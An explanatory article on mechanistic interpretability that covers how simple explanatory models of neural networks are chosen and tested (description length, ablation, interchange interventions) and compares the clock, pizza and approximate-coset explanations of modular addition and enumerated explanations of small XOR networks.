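# Choosing and Validating Simple Explanations of What Neural Networks Compute

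## What it means to explain a network with a simpler model

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network gets from its inputs to its outputs. Researchers usually produce an explanatory model, which is a description of what the network computes and how, and is far simpler than the network itself. It can be an algorithm a few lines long, a small subset of the network's parts, or a list of the input properties that the network detects. Researchers need such descriptions because nobody writes a network's rules by hand. Engineers choose the layout and the training procedure, and training then sets millions or billions of numerical parameters.

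Several explanatory models may fit the same network, and most of the difficulty is in choosing one and testing that choice. This also raises the deeper questions of whether a network has a single correct simple explanation, and whether its processing divides into natural categories that such an explanation could use.

### Networks, weights and activations

A neural network passes a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, through a series of layers that do simple arithmetic. Each layer multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the products, and applies a simple non-linear function to each sum, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. The results, called activations, are the input to the next layer. A neuron is a unit that produces one activation. After training, the weights are fixed, but the activations depend on the network's input.

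Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe the transformer, the design behind most current language models, as a set of parts that read from and write to a shared store. The network cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a running list of numbers for each token. This list is the residual stream. If h is the stream before a layer, the layer changes it in two steps:

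h′ = h + Attn(h), and then h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Attn stands for a group of attention heads. For each token, a head computes how much weight to give other tokens and brings over a weighted mixture of their information. MLP stands for a multilayer perceptron, a small ordinary network that transforms each token's list separately. The parts only add to the stream, so its final state is the starting list plus all their contributions (leaving aside some rescaling). This lets a researcher look at one head's contribution on its own. The small version of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI language model that is still a common test subject, has 12 layers and a stream of 768 numbers per token.

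A researcher who has a network's weights can compute every output exactly, along with the effect of any internal change, so no other description can be more accurate. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, start from this fact and observe that nobody they know feels they understand how such a network works. They argue that a compact description is missing. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet three rules are enough for unbeatable play. For Go, nobody has found a compact way to state how good a position is.

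They were not optimistic about simplifying networks trained on rich tasks, because much of what such a network stores is facts about the world, with no pattern that would shorten them. They give the example of adults knowing that balloons are made of rubber or foil and are often held by children or clowns. Networks for ImageNet, a standard image-classification benchmark, could not readily be compressed below about 100,000 parameters at the time, and people could not make sense of even the compressed versions.

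Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, are more hopeful. They conjecture that humans can understand the algorithms networks use to generalise to new inputs, and concede that the whole project is intractable if the conjecture is false. They also note that a compact description may not be easier to understand, since a zip file is shorter than the original but not obviously easier for anyone to understand. Part of this disagreement seems to be about scope. The balloon argument applies to everything a network has stored. Someone who asks only how a network adds two numbers is studying a behaviour that very likely has a pattern, and can explain it without settling whether the rest of the network is compressible.

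### Matching the outputs and matching the inside

An explanatory model has behavioural accuracy if it gives the same outputs as the network. It has mechanistic accuracy if it also goes through the same internal steps, so that it correctly predicts what the network will do when its activations are altered partway through. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call these properties behavioural and explanatory faithfulness, and define the second by how closely the explanation's intermediate values match the network's activations at each layer. Both kinds of faithfulness are judged against the network rather than the right answer, so if a network answers 13 to 7 + 5, a faithful explanation gives 13 too.

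Two systems can give the same output for every input and still compute it differently. Suppose two systems each add three numbers, a, b and c. System A computes a + b, stores the result, and then adds c. System B computes b + c, stores the result, and then adds a. Their outputs always match, so testing outputs can't distinguish them. On the input 1, 2, 3, for example, both return 6. But if we overwrite the stored number with 0, System A returns 0 + 3 = 3 and System B returns 0 + 1 = 1. The number of candidate explanations is also unlimited. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) point out in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* that one can add useless steps to any algorithm without changing its answers.

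Whether the difference matters depends on the purpose. Behavioural accuracy may be enough for forecasting a network's answers to familiar questions. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) define understanding more strictly, as the ability to use knowledge of the mechanism, meaning the internal steps the network takes, to predict behaviour on arbitrary inputs or to reach practical goals such as control. Someone who mistook System A for System B and tried to change how it treats a + b would edit the wrong quantity.

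Observing a network's activations without changing them can show what information they contain, but not whether the network uses it. A common tool for this is the probe, a small classifier that researchers train to read some property off the activations. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) constructed a simple network in which a probe finds information that, by design, has no effect on the output. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the example of a language model that refuses harmful requests. If a probe predicts refusals from a layer's activations, a researcher may say that refusal is decodable from that layer, but has to intervene on the network before saying that the layer computes refusal.

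### Counting simplicity in bits

Simplicity and accuracy usually pull against each other, and it helps to have both on one scale. The minimum description length principle provides one. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, explains it through compression. A short program can print the string 0001 repeated 2,500 times, because the string has a pattern. For 10,000 coin tosses the shortest program will almost certainly be about as long as the tosses themselves. To explain data D with a model M, one adds two lengths and looks for the model with the smallest sum:

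L(M) + L(D|M)

L(M) is the number of bits needed to write down the model, and L(D|M) is the number needed to write down the data for a reader who already has the model. That reader needs only the model's mistakes, so L(D|M) is small when the model fits well.

Suppose a network answers yes or no, and D is its answers to 1,000 inputs that the reader can also see. Without a model, listing the answers takes one bit each, or 1,000 bits. Now suppose a researcher finds a 40-bit rule that gives the network's answer on all but 20 inputs. The reader must also learn the number of exceptions, which takes about 10 bits because it could be anything from 0 to 1,000. Identifying the exceptions takes about 138 more bits, because there are about 3.4 × 10⁴¹ ways to pick 20 inputs out of 1,000. For a 120-bit rule with 2 exceptions, identifying them takes only 19 bits, because there are only 499,500 possible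 pairs.

| Explanation | Writing the rule | Number of errors | Locating the errors | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | none | none | none | 1,000 |
| 40-bit rule, 20 errors | 40 | 10 | 138 | 188 |
| 120-bit rule, 2 errors | 120 | 10 | 19 | 149 |

The longer rule has the smaller total, because its extra 80 bits save 119 bits of corrections. But the result depends on how much behaviour there is to explain, and more evidence can justify a more complicated explanation. With 500 inputs and the same error rates (10 errors against 1), the short rule has the smaller total, about 117 bits against 138.

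It is also useful to compare the share of bits that correct errors. *Local Compositional Complexity* (2025), which uses a similar split for images, speech and other data, reports that random noise has a very long total description, nearly all of it in the part that corrects errors. For the short rule, that share is 148 of 188 bits, compared with 29 of 149 for the longer rule.

The weak point of the method is L(M), because the length of a rule depends on the language it is written in. If the 120-bit rule uses a concept that has a word in one language but needs a long definition in another, its length might rise to 170 bits in the second language. Its total would then be 199 bits, and the 40-bit rule would win. Grünwald cites a theorem that limits this effect. For any two general-purpose programming languages, the lengths of the shortest descriptions of the same data differ by no more than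 a constant, however long the data. For small data, that constant can be large enough to decide which rule wins, and in the example above a shift of 40 bits is enough to reverse the ranking. No program can find the shortest description for every possible set of data, so in general nobody can be sure of having found it. When the model contains adjustable numbers, as a neural network does, *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) notes that one must round them to some precision before counting their bits, and that the precision affects the trade-off.

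In most of statistics, D is a noisy sample from an unknown source, and a good model should leave the noise unexplained. A neural network, by contrast, is fully available, and its output can be computed for any input, so every exception to the rule is a place where the explanation is wrong about the network. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, conclude that one need not minimise the sum. They set a minimum level of faithfulness and then look for the least complex explanation that reaches it. In the example, the 40-bit rule is the right choice if the minimum is 95 percent agreement, and the 120-bit rule is the right choice if it is 99 percent. This is cleaner than trading errors against length, but theory does not supply the minimum, so the user still has to choose it. The result also still depends on the language used to describe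 the explanation, since Gauderis and colleagues accept that complexity varies with the interpreter's goals and prior knowledge.

They apply the floor to each component of the network as well as to the final output. Otherwise an explanation could describe some component as "a mathematical function", which is true but uninformative. The worked example measured only behavioural accuracy, because D held only ordinary outputs. The formula also allows D to hold the network's outputs after someone has altered its internals, in which case an explanation with the wrong mechanism needs extra bits to correct its mistakes.

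### Ablation and interchange interventions

The crudest alteration is ablation, which removes a component's contribution by setting it to zero, to its average, or to its value on another input. Barez and colleagues use ablation to score a component's necessity, which is the fraction of performance lost when it is ablated, and its sufficiency, which is the fraction that remains when everything else is ablated. They recommend comparing both scores with the effect of ablating random components of the same size, since removing almost any large part of a network lowers performance somewhat.

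Suppose a network adds three digits, a, b and c, perfectly by first computing a + b, and the activations holding a + b grow in proportion to it. Setting those activations to their average makes the network return c + 9, because 9 is the average sum of two digits. That answer is right only when a + b is 9, which is one case in ten, so the necessity score is 0.9. The part clearly matters, but a part that held b + c would get the same score, so we can't tell from the score which sum the network computes. Ablation can also miss a part that matters, because networks often have redundant pathways that carry the behaviour when one of them is gone. Joshi and colleagues add that a drop in performance after ablating a circuit (a subset of components and connections that supposedly carries out a task) does not show that the behaviour has a unique location.

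An interchange intervention uses two inputs, which *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) calls the base and the source. The researcher runs the network on the source and records the activations of one part. Then the researcher runs the network on the base, replacing that part's activations with the recorded ones and letting the rest of the computation proceed. The researcher does the same to the matching variable in the proposed algorithm, and the two outputs should agree.

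Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a network that supposedly computes (a + b) + c. The base input is 1, 2, 3, for which the network returns 6, and the source input is 4, 5, 6. In the algorithm, replacing a + b with its source value gives 9 + 3 = 12. If the chosen part of the network holds a + b, replacing its value with the one from the source input should make the network return 12 too, which is the correct sum for neither input.

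This particular pair of inputs is a weak test, however. Each source number exceeds its base number by exactly 3, so swapping in any two of them adds 6 to the answer. A part that held b + c would give 11 + 1 = 12. The source 4, 6, 9 avoids the coincidence:

| What the swapped part holds | Output with source 4, 5, 6 | Output with source 4, 6, 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing that affects the output | 6 | 6 |
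| a | 9 | 9 |
| b | 9 | 10 |
| c | 9 | 12 |
| a + b | 12 | 13 |
| a + c | 12 | 15 |
| b + c | 12 | 16 |
| a + b + c | 15 | 19 |

One pair of inputs is never enough in any case, so researchers run many and report the interchange intervention accuracy:

accuracy = (pairs on which network and algorithm give the same output after the swap) ÷ (pairs tested)

If 930 out of 1,000 pairs agree, the accuracy is 0.93. The natural baseline is above zero because some pairs agree by chance. With all digits drawn at random, a part that held b + c would still match the predictions for a + b on 6.7 percent of pairs, and so would a part that the network ignores. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) sets out the theory of causal abstraction, in which the score measures how similarly a network and a simpler algorithm respond to matching interventions.

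Pîslar and colleagues ran the test on GPT-2 small, which they trained further until it added three numbers between 1 and 10 without error. At each layer, they tested which quantities they could swap. The relevant activations need not sit in particular neurons, so the researchers searched for a set of 64, 128 or 256 directions in the residual stream whose contents behaved like the proposed variable. Up to layer 4 they could swap each of the three numbers separately, so the network had not yet added anything. At layer 11 only the total remained. In the layers between, (a + b) + c scored better than the other two orders of addition, probably because GPT-2 can use earlier tokens but not later ones. It was still only partly accurate there, and the network did not move from separate numbers to the total in distinct steps.

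The hypothesis that a layer holds the complete total scored perfectly at every layer, including the early ones where the network had not yet added anything. A swap that transfers all the network's information about the source input also makes it output the source's answer, whether or not it has computed the sum yet. An algorithm with no intermediate steps is likewise faithful to any network. Because a high accuracy score means little without knowing how much the hypothesis could have got wrong, Pîslar and colleagues report both the interchange intervention accuracy and the number of inputs for which the hypothesis specifies some internal structure.

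### Where candidate explanations come from

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, describe two strategies for finding a candidate explanation. In the first, "where-then-what", the researcher starts by looking for a circuit that reproduces the network's behaviour on its own. The circuit error is the share of inputs on which the circuit and the full network disagree. Large networks contain too many possible circuits to try them all, so existing methods score components one at a time and keep those that matter. The researcher then works out what the remaining components compute. Méloux and colleagues require this interpretation to be consistent. If the circuit is interpreted as adding a and b, for example, reading their values off the activations and adding them must give the same result as letting the network run on and reading off the variable that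 stands for the sum.

The opposite strategy, "what-then-where", begins with an algorithm. Geiger and colleagues propose one, search for parts of the network that could hold its variables, and check the match with interchange interventions. They tried this on two networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another, using sentences full of quantifiers and negations. A network based on the language model BERT got 88 percent of the problems right, and its internals partly matched a tree-shaped algorithm from logic. An older type of network got 46 percent right and showed no such match. Sharkey and colleagues similarly distinguish finding roles for given components from finding components for given roles, though their second approach usually starts from single concepts rather than whole algorithms.

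A researcher who starts from a circuit may find a small set of parts that reproduces the behaviour but that nobody can interpret. Starting from an algorithm, though, can only confirm ideas that somebody has already had, and Méloux and colleagues note that no systematic method exists for deciding which algorithms to try. This is a serious limitation when networks solve problems in ways people would not. For example, Sharkey and colleagues describe a small transformer that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, by a method based on Fourier transforms that researchers understood only in retrospect.

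## Modular addition: rival algorithms for one task

Modular addition means adding two numbers, a and b, and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number p. For example, 8 + 6 is 2 modulo 12, because 14 divided by 12 leaves a remainder of 2. There are only p² possible input pairs, so a researcher can check a small network on every one of them. This has made the task a standard test for reverse engineering, but researchers still disagree about how networks with perfect accuracy compute the answer.

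### The clock algorithm

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. It had four attention heads and an MLP of 512 neurons, and they trained it on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon memorised those pairs but did badly on the rest. After around 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100 percent. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

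Nanda and colleagues concluded that the network treats numbers as angles. For a whole number k, called the frequency, let w = 2πk/113. The number a then sits on a circle at the angle wa, and the algorithm has four steps:

1. The embedding, which is the set of weights that turns each token into a list of numbers, produces cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. The attention heads and the MLP combine these into the cosine and sine of the summed angle, using the identities cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
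3. The output weights give each candidate answer c the score cos(w(a+b−c)), which is highest when c is the right answer.
4. The network adds up the scores from several frequencies and picks the candidate with the highest total.

One frequency would be enough in principle, but the margin would be tiny. Because 113 is prime, each frequency spreads the 113 numbers evenly around the circle, so the right answer scores 1 and the two wrong answers nearest to it on the circle score 0.998. This network used five frequencies (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). A wrong answer that scores well at one of them usually scores badly at others. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5, and the number just above it would score about −2.

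The evidence came partly from the weights. A Fourier transform rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves, and the embedding contained only six of the 56 possible frequencies, five of which mattered later in the network. Ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of those five frequencies, were enough to rebuild the weights leading from the MLP to the 113 answers with an error below 0.55 percent. Along those directions, cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)) accounted for 93 to 98 percent of the variance in the MLP's activations. A weighted sum of the five cosines accounted for 95 percent of the variance in the final scores.

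Nanda and colleagues also ran ablations and measured the loss, a penalty that grows as the network gives less probability to the right answer. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss considerably, while removing everything except the five frequencies lowered it by 70 percent. Removing the ten directions from the MLP's activations raised the loss to 5.27, higher than the 4.73 that results from giving all 113 answers equal probability.

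The drop in loss shows that the other frequencies do not help with the task. It is weaker evidence that the formula is faithful to the network, since an idealised algorithm with lower loss than the network must differ from it. Here the difference includes the 5 percent of variance that the formula leaves out.

The training history provided a more independent check. Nanda and colleagues defined a restricted loss, which keeps only the key frequencies, and an excluded loss, which removes them and tests what is left on the training pairs. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised the training pairs without using the key frequencies. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall, while accuracy on unseen pairs hardly moved. So the network was building the algorithm well before that accuracy jumped. The jump came in the last phase, when weight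 decay, a training rule that shrinks weights, removed the memorised answers. Researchers can compute these two measures only after training has finished and shown which frequencies matter. Nanda and colleagues say they have no general way to predict when such a jump will happen.

### The pizza algorithm

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) named the explanation of Nanda and colleagues the clock algorithm and found networks that it does not fit. They trained two kinds of transformer to add modulo 59. Model B was a standard transformer. In Model A, they fixed the attention to weight both numbers equally, so its attention heads could only average their inputs. Both models placed the numbers on circles.

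The average of two points on a circle is the midpoint between them, which lies inside the circle. Modulo 12 with w = 2π/12, each hour is 30 degrees, so 8 is at 240 degrees and 6 is at 180. Their midpoint lies in the direction of 210 degrees, at 0.87 of the radius. Doubling 210 gives 420 degrees, which is the same as 60, the position of 2. In general the midpoint is

cos(w(a−b)/2) × [cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2)]

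The network therefore has to double the angle, and absolute values are enough for that, because |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly cos 2t. An MLP can produce an absolute value easily by adding two neurons that replace negative inputs with zero, one for x and one for −x. The final score for answer c is

|cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c))

This is the clock score with an extra factor, and the factor depends on how far apart the two inputs are. For a single frequency modulo 12, the two explanations predict the following:

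| Sum | Right answer | Extra factor | Lead over the next-best answer, clock | Lead over the next-best answer, pizza |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 + 7 | 2 | 1 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 8 + 6 | 2 | 0.87 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 11 + 3 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| 8 + 2 | 10 | 0 | 0.13 | 0 |

The pizza algorithm fails in the last row. 8 and 2 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the circle. The midpoint of 7 and 1 is also the centre, but 8 + 2 is 10 and 7 + 1 is 8, so the answer can't be recovered from the midpoint. Modulo 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite and the factor never falls below about 0.03, but nearly opposite pairs still get very weak scores. Using several frequencies helps, because a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle is usually closer together on another.

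### Telling the networks apart

To see each circle's contribution, Zhong and colleagues rebuilt the embeddings from one circle at a time. The pizza formula then accounted for 99 percent of the variance in Model A's scores, and the clock formula for 75 percent. With a single circle, Model A answered 32.8 percent of questions correctly. Its accuracy fell to zero at particular values of a − b, while Model B's accuracy did not depend on a − b.

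Gradient symmetricity is a measure meant to sort many networks automatically. It compares how a small change to a's embedding affects an output score with how the same change to b's embedding affects it, and equals 1 when the effects always point in the same direction. The effects match when a network averages its inputs, but the clock algorithm multiplies them, so the effect of changing one depends on the value of the other. Gradient symmetricity was 0.99 for Model A and 0.33 for Model B.

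Distance irrelevance looks at the scores that right answers receive:

distance irrelevance = (average spread of those scores among pairs with the same a − b) ÷ (spread among all pairs)

Distance irrelevance is low when a − b explains most of the variation, as the pizza formula predicts. Model A scored 0.17 and Model B scored 0.85.

Zhong and colleagues used these measures to study what determines which algorithm a network learns. They trained many networks with different mixes of constant and ordinary attention. Networks with mostly constant attention learned the pizza algorithm, while those with mostly ordinary attention learned the clock algorithm, and the transition was fairly sharp. Wider networks needed a larger share of ordinary attention before they switched to the clock. Zhong and colleagues suggest that this is because extra width makes the linear layers more capable but does little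 for attention. They tested the effects of the attention mix and width directly, but this explanation is a conjecture.

The comparison also leaves out most of the networks Zhong and colleagues trained. Only 34 percent of the one-layer transformers, and between 6 and 12 percent of those with two to four layers, had embeddings that passed their strict test for circles. The others arranged numbers along lines or more complicated curves, which they did not analyse in detail. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) describes the circular layout as a robust regularity across studies of modular addition. Both may be right, since the other studies used different designs and training settings, but it is not safe to assume that every network that can add uses a circular layout.

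### The MLP as numerical integration

Both explanations still treated the MLP partly as a black box. Zhong and colleagues knew that it doubled the angle because they had run it on every input and looked at the results. In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) worked out how it does this in networks with constant attention.

Numerical integration estimates the area under a curve by adding up thin rectangles. Yip and colleagues found that each neuron acts as one rectangle. Almost every neuron works mainly at a single frequency and has a phase φ, which is the shift of its wave. Its activation is proportional to ReLU[cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)], where ReLU means replacing negative values with zero, and it contributes to answer c with a weight proportional to cos(wc + 2φ). The phase in the output weight is twice the phase in the input. If the phases are spread evenly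 around the circle, adding up the neurons approximates an integral with a known value:

∫ ReLU[cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)] × cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a+b−c)), for φ from −π to π

This happens because cutting off the negative half of a wave turns it into a mixture of a constant, the original wave, a wave of twice the frequency and some smaller, faster ones. The output weights go through two cycles as φ goes round once, so over the full circle everything cancels except the wave of twice the frequency. The extra factor |cos(w(a−b)/2)| only scales all the neurons equally.

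In the main network Yip and colleagues studied, the sum over neurons differed from the exact integral by 3 to 5 percent, depending on the frequency. They also used the explanation to prove upper limits on this error without running every input, which is possible only if the explanation captures some real structure in the weights. The proven limits were 48 to 70 percent, which is better than the 100 percent a useless explanation would give but more than ten times the true error. They attribute the gap to an incomplete understanding of how the network spaces its rectangles.

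They then trained 151 networks from different random starting points. In 100 of them, every neuron's input weights had the same main frequency as its output weights, and another 27 had fewer than ten exceptions among 512 neurons. Within the 100, the integration error was below 10 percent for 82 percent of the frequencies. The explanation seems to fit most of the trained networks, though a sizeable minority fit it less well.

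He, Wang and colleagues (2026) found the same doubled phases in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, using networks without attention that added modulo 23. The phases at each frequency were again nearly evenly spread. They describe the result as a majority vote in which the neurons' individual errors cancel, the same cancellation that makes the integral work. They also explain why each neuron settles on one frequency. Its random starting weights contain several frequencies, and the one with the largest initial size and the best-matched phases grows exponentially faster than the rest. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) objects that this analysis assumes waves are the right description by splitting the weights into Fourier waves from the outset. That paper tries instead to derive the waves from statistics of the training data.

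Looking inside the MLP also turned up a problem for the pizza explanation. When Yip and colleagues fitted both formulas to the complete output scores, the clock formula accounted for 98 percent of the variance and the pizza formula for only 86 percent, even though these networks had constant attention. They traced this to a second, weaker wave in most neurons, at twice the main frequency. It adds to the scores a term proportional to

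−cos(w(a−b)) × cos(w(a+b−c))

This term helps most where the pizza factor is close to zero. If the term has half the weight of the main term, the combined factor is 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 for 8 + 2 modulo 12, and 0.87 − 0.25 = 0.62 for 8 + 6. The combined factor stays between 0.5 and 0.75, so the scores look much more like the clock's, whose factor is constant. When Yip and colleagues kept only the part of the scores that comes from absolute values, the ranking reversed, with 99 percent for the pizza formula and 85 percent for the clock.

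Zhong and colleagues fitted the formulas to one circle at a time, which removes any input at the doubled frequency. Their distance measure depends only on the share of the variation in the correct answers' scores that a − b explains, however small that variation is. A network can therefore appear to use the pizza algorithm by that measure even when the clock formula fits its scores better overall.

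### An approximate Chinese remainder theorem

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the clock and the pizza are two versions of a single algorithm. They start from the Chinese remainder theorem, which splits one large modular problem into several small ones. Since 12 = 3 × 4, and 3 and 4 have no common factor, any number from 0 to 11 is determined by its remainders after division by 3 and by 4. To add 8 and 6 modulo 12, first divide each by 3. The remainders are 2 and 0, which add to 2, so the answer must be 2, 5, 8 or 11. After division by 4, the remainders are 0 and 2, which also add to 2, so the answer must be 2, 6 or 10. Only 2 is on both lists. Each list is a coset, which here means a set of numbers that share a remainder.

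The theorem does not help with 59 or 113, which are prime. McCracken and colleagues therefore define an approximate coset, a set of numbers that lie close together on the circle for some frequency. Zhong and colleagues' Model A, for example, had 17 and 3 among its frequencies. Modulo 59, neighbours on the circle for frequency 17 differ by 7, because 17 × 7 is 119, or two full turns plus 1. The five numbers centred on 10 are then 55, 3, 10, 17 and 24. For frequency 3, neighbours differ by 20, and the five numbers are 29, 49, 10, 30 and 50. Only 10 is in both sets. A real neuron's response fades with distance along the circle instead of stopping after five numbers, but combining frequencies still narrows down the answer in the same way.

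They also prove that a few frequencies are enough. Suppose the frequencies are random and count equally, so that with m of them the right answer scores m. With probability at least ρ, it leads every wrong answer by more than δm if

m > [2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)] ÷ [ln(π/δ) − 1]

where n is the modulus. For n = 113, four frequencies give at least an even chance of a lead greater than a tenth of the top score. For n = 1,130, six are enough. The number needed grows with the logarithm of n, much as the number of factors does in the exact theorem.

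To test this, McCracken and colleagues trained MLPs and both of Zhong and colleagues' designs, with one to four layers and many training settings. The number of frequencies grew roughly logarithmically with the modulus n, whether or not n was prime. First-layer neurons nearly always fitted a simple sum of one wave in a and one in b. Over a wide range of settings, replacing the neurons with fitted waves kept accuracy at 100 percent. The later layers of transformers also needed waves in a + b, as in the clock. For the composite modulus 66, all the designs tended to use frequencies that give exact cosets.

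The preference at 66 is the most specific support for the remainder-theorem explanation. Much of the other evidence shows that neurons follow waves and that a handful of frequencies is enough, which the clock and pizza explanations already included. Any neuron that follows a smooth wave will respond most to numbers that are close together on its circle, so finding approximate cosets adds little once the waves are known. The logarithmic count also fails for MLPs with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding, which learn about n/2 frequencies. McCracken and colleagues do not know why.

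In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), an overlapping group, go further and argue that the clock does not occur naturally at all. In a clock network, all pairs of numbers with the same sum should end up at the same point on a circle. The group looked at the inputs to groups of first-layer neurons and found that the pairs filled a disc, as they do when a network averages, even in a clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published. Across hundreds of networks, the neurons' phases were distributed almost identically with constant and with ordinary attention. The distance between the two distributions was about 0.03, where 0 means identical, compared with 0.29 for the most different pair of designs in the study.

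Their other measurements are less one-sided. For gradient symmetricity, the same two designs were 0.78 apart, compared with 1.35 for the most different pair. They also report that a few neurons in networks with ordinary attention respond to a wave in a + b, which requires multiplication. Nanda and colleagues had found that two of their four attention heads computed approximate products. Most likely, networks with ordinary attention mainly average in the first layer but also do some multiplying. The evidence rules out a pure clock in the networks they examined, but it does not show that attention makes no difference.

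### Rotations or cosets in other groups

A similar dispute arose over a more general task, combining two elements of a group. A group is a set of operations that one can combine and undo, such as the 120 ways to shuffle five cards. Given two shuffles, the network has to name the single shuffle that has the same effect as doing one after the other. Addition modulo p is a special case in which the operations are turns of a circle.

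Chughtai, Chan and Nanda extended the clock algorithm to such groups in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), using representation theory. This theory assigns a matrix to each element of a group so that multiplying two elements' matrices gives the matrix of their combination. For modular addition the matrices are rotations, and multiplying them adds the angles. On this account, a network trained on shuffles multiplies larger matrices and compares the product with the matrix of each candidate answer.

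According to McCracken and colleagues, Stander and colleagues then analyzed the inner workings of networks trained on shuffles under the same conditions and found circuits based on cosets. McCracken and colleagues regard this as refuting the claim that networks solve all group tasks by multiplying matrices. For shuffles, a coset can be the set of all shuffles that put a given card on top. One circuit can determine which card ends up on top, other circuits can determine the cards in other positions, and together these results leave only one possible shuffle.

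That counts against matrix multiplication as the universal mechanism, but cosets and representations can describe the same structure. Modulo 12, frequency 3 turns each number into a multiple of 90 degrees, so 180 degrees corresponds to 2, 6 and 10, the coset of numbers that leave remainder 2 when divided by 4. A researcher who finds this wave in a network's weights has found both a representation and a coset, and has to look at the operations the network performs on it to see whether the network multiplies rotations or just detects coset membership. McCracken and colleagues conjecture that approximate cosets will explain networks trained on every group. They tested the modular case themselves, relied on Stander and colleagues for shuffles, and left the many groups between these extremes to future work.

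### What counts as the same algorithm

Interchange interventions show how the clock and pizza explanations differ. According to the clock explanation, the network reaches a stage where only the sum matters. Suppose a researcher runs a one-frequency network on 8 + 6 modulo 12 and, at that stage, replaces the activations with those from 7 + 7. Both explanations predict that the network will still answer 2, so comparing only the answers can't distinguish them. But the clock explanation predicts that the score for 2 will stay the same, while the pizza explanation predicts that it will rise from 0.87 to 1. Whether two networks count as running the same algorithm therefore depends partly on whether an explanation must predict the scores or only the answers.

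More detail does not always favour the more accurate mechanism, though. In Yip and colleagues' main network, the clock formula was both shorter than the pizza formula and a better fit to the scores, so description length would strongly favour it. Yet the attention in that network only averages its inputs, and the clock-like scores come from a pizza calculation plus a correction. Someone who fitted formulas to the outputs would have chosen the wrong mechanism. Yip and colleagues found the pizza calculation by separating the contributions inside the network.

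McCracken and colleagues deliberately describe networks at a more abstract level. They compare this to breadth-first search, a standard method for exploring a network of links, which remains the same algorithm whether a programmer stores the waiting items in a linked list or a queue. The comparison works well for explaining why so few frequencies are enough, because that argument applies to both designs. It is less helpful to someone who plans to shrink a network to a single frequency, because only the pizza explanation predicts which sums will then fail. It predicts failures when the inputs are nearly opposite on the remaining circle, and the approximate remainder theorem makes no such prediction.

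## XOR and built-in programs: small networks whose explanations can be checked

The disputed explanations for modular addition are only the few that researchers thought of. For a small enough network, however, a computer can list and test every explanation of a given kind. Méloux and colleagues did this to find out whether explanations are identifiable, meaning that only one passes the tests. Other researchers build a network that implements a known program, then check whether a method finds that program.

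### Every explanation of an XOR network

Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute XOR, a function of two inputs that returns 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Their main example had two hidden layers of three neurons each. They allowed only explanations made of logic gates, which are simple functions on zeros and ones, such as AND, OR and NOT.

For the circuit-first strategy, they deleted parts of the network in every possible combination and ran each remaining circuit as its own network. Of these circuits, 85 computed XOR without error. For each neuron in those 85, they then looked for a threshold that would split its activations into zeros and ones and make it act as a logic gate on the neurons before it. Often several gates fitted, and they kept every combination that worked. The circuits had an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

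For the algorithm-first strategy, they wrote two logical formulas for XOR and searched for neurons that could hold each formula's intermediate values. They accepted only mappings with perfect interchange intervention accuracy and discarded any mapping contained in a broader one. This left 159 mappings, including some for each formula, so even perfect accuracy was not enough to determine which algorithm the network used or where.

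### Two explanations that disagree

Méloux and colleagues list the results in more detail for another XOR network of the same size, which had 59 perfect circuits. One of the sparsest uses four hidden neurons. Call them P and Q in the first hidden layer, and R and S in the second. Two of its interpretations agree on what these neurons compute:

| Inputs | P: not both inputs are 1 | Q: neither input is 1 | R: if P then Q | S: P or Q | Correct output |
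|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The two interpretations differ on the output neuron. In one, it computes NOT R regardless of S, and in the other, it returns 1 only when S is 1 and R is 0. Both rules give the right answer in every row. They would differ only if R and S were both 0, which no input produces.

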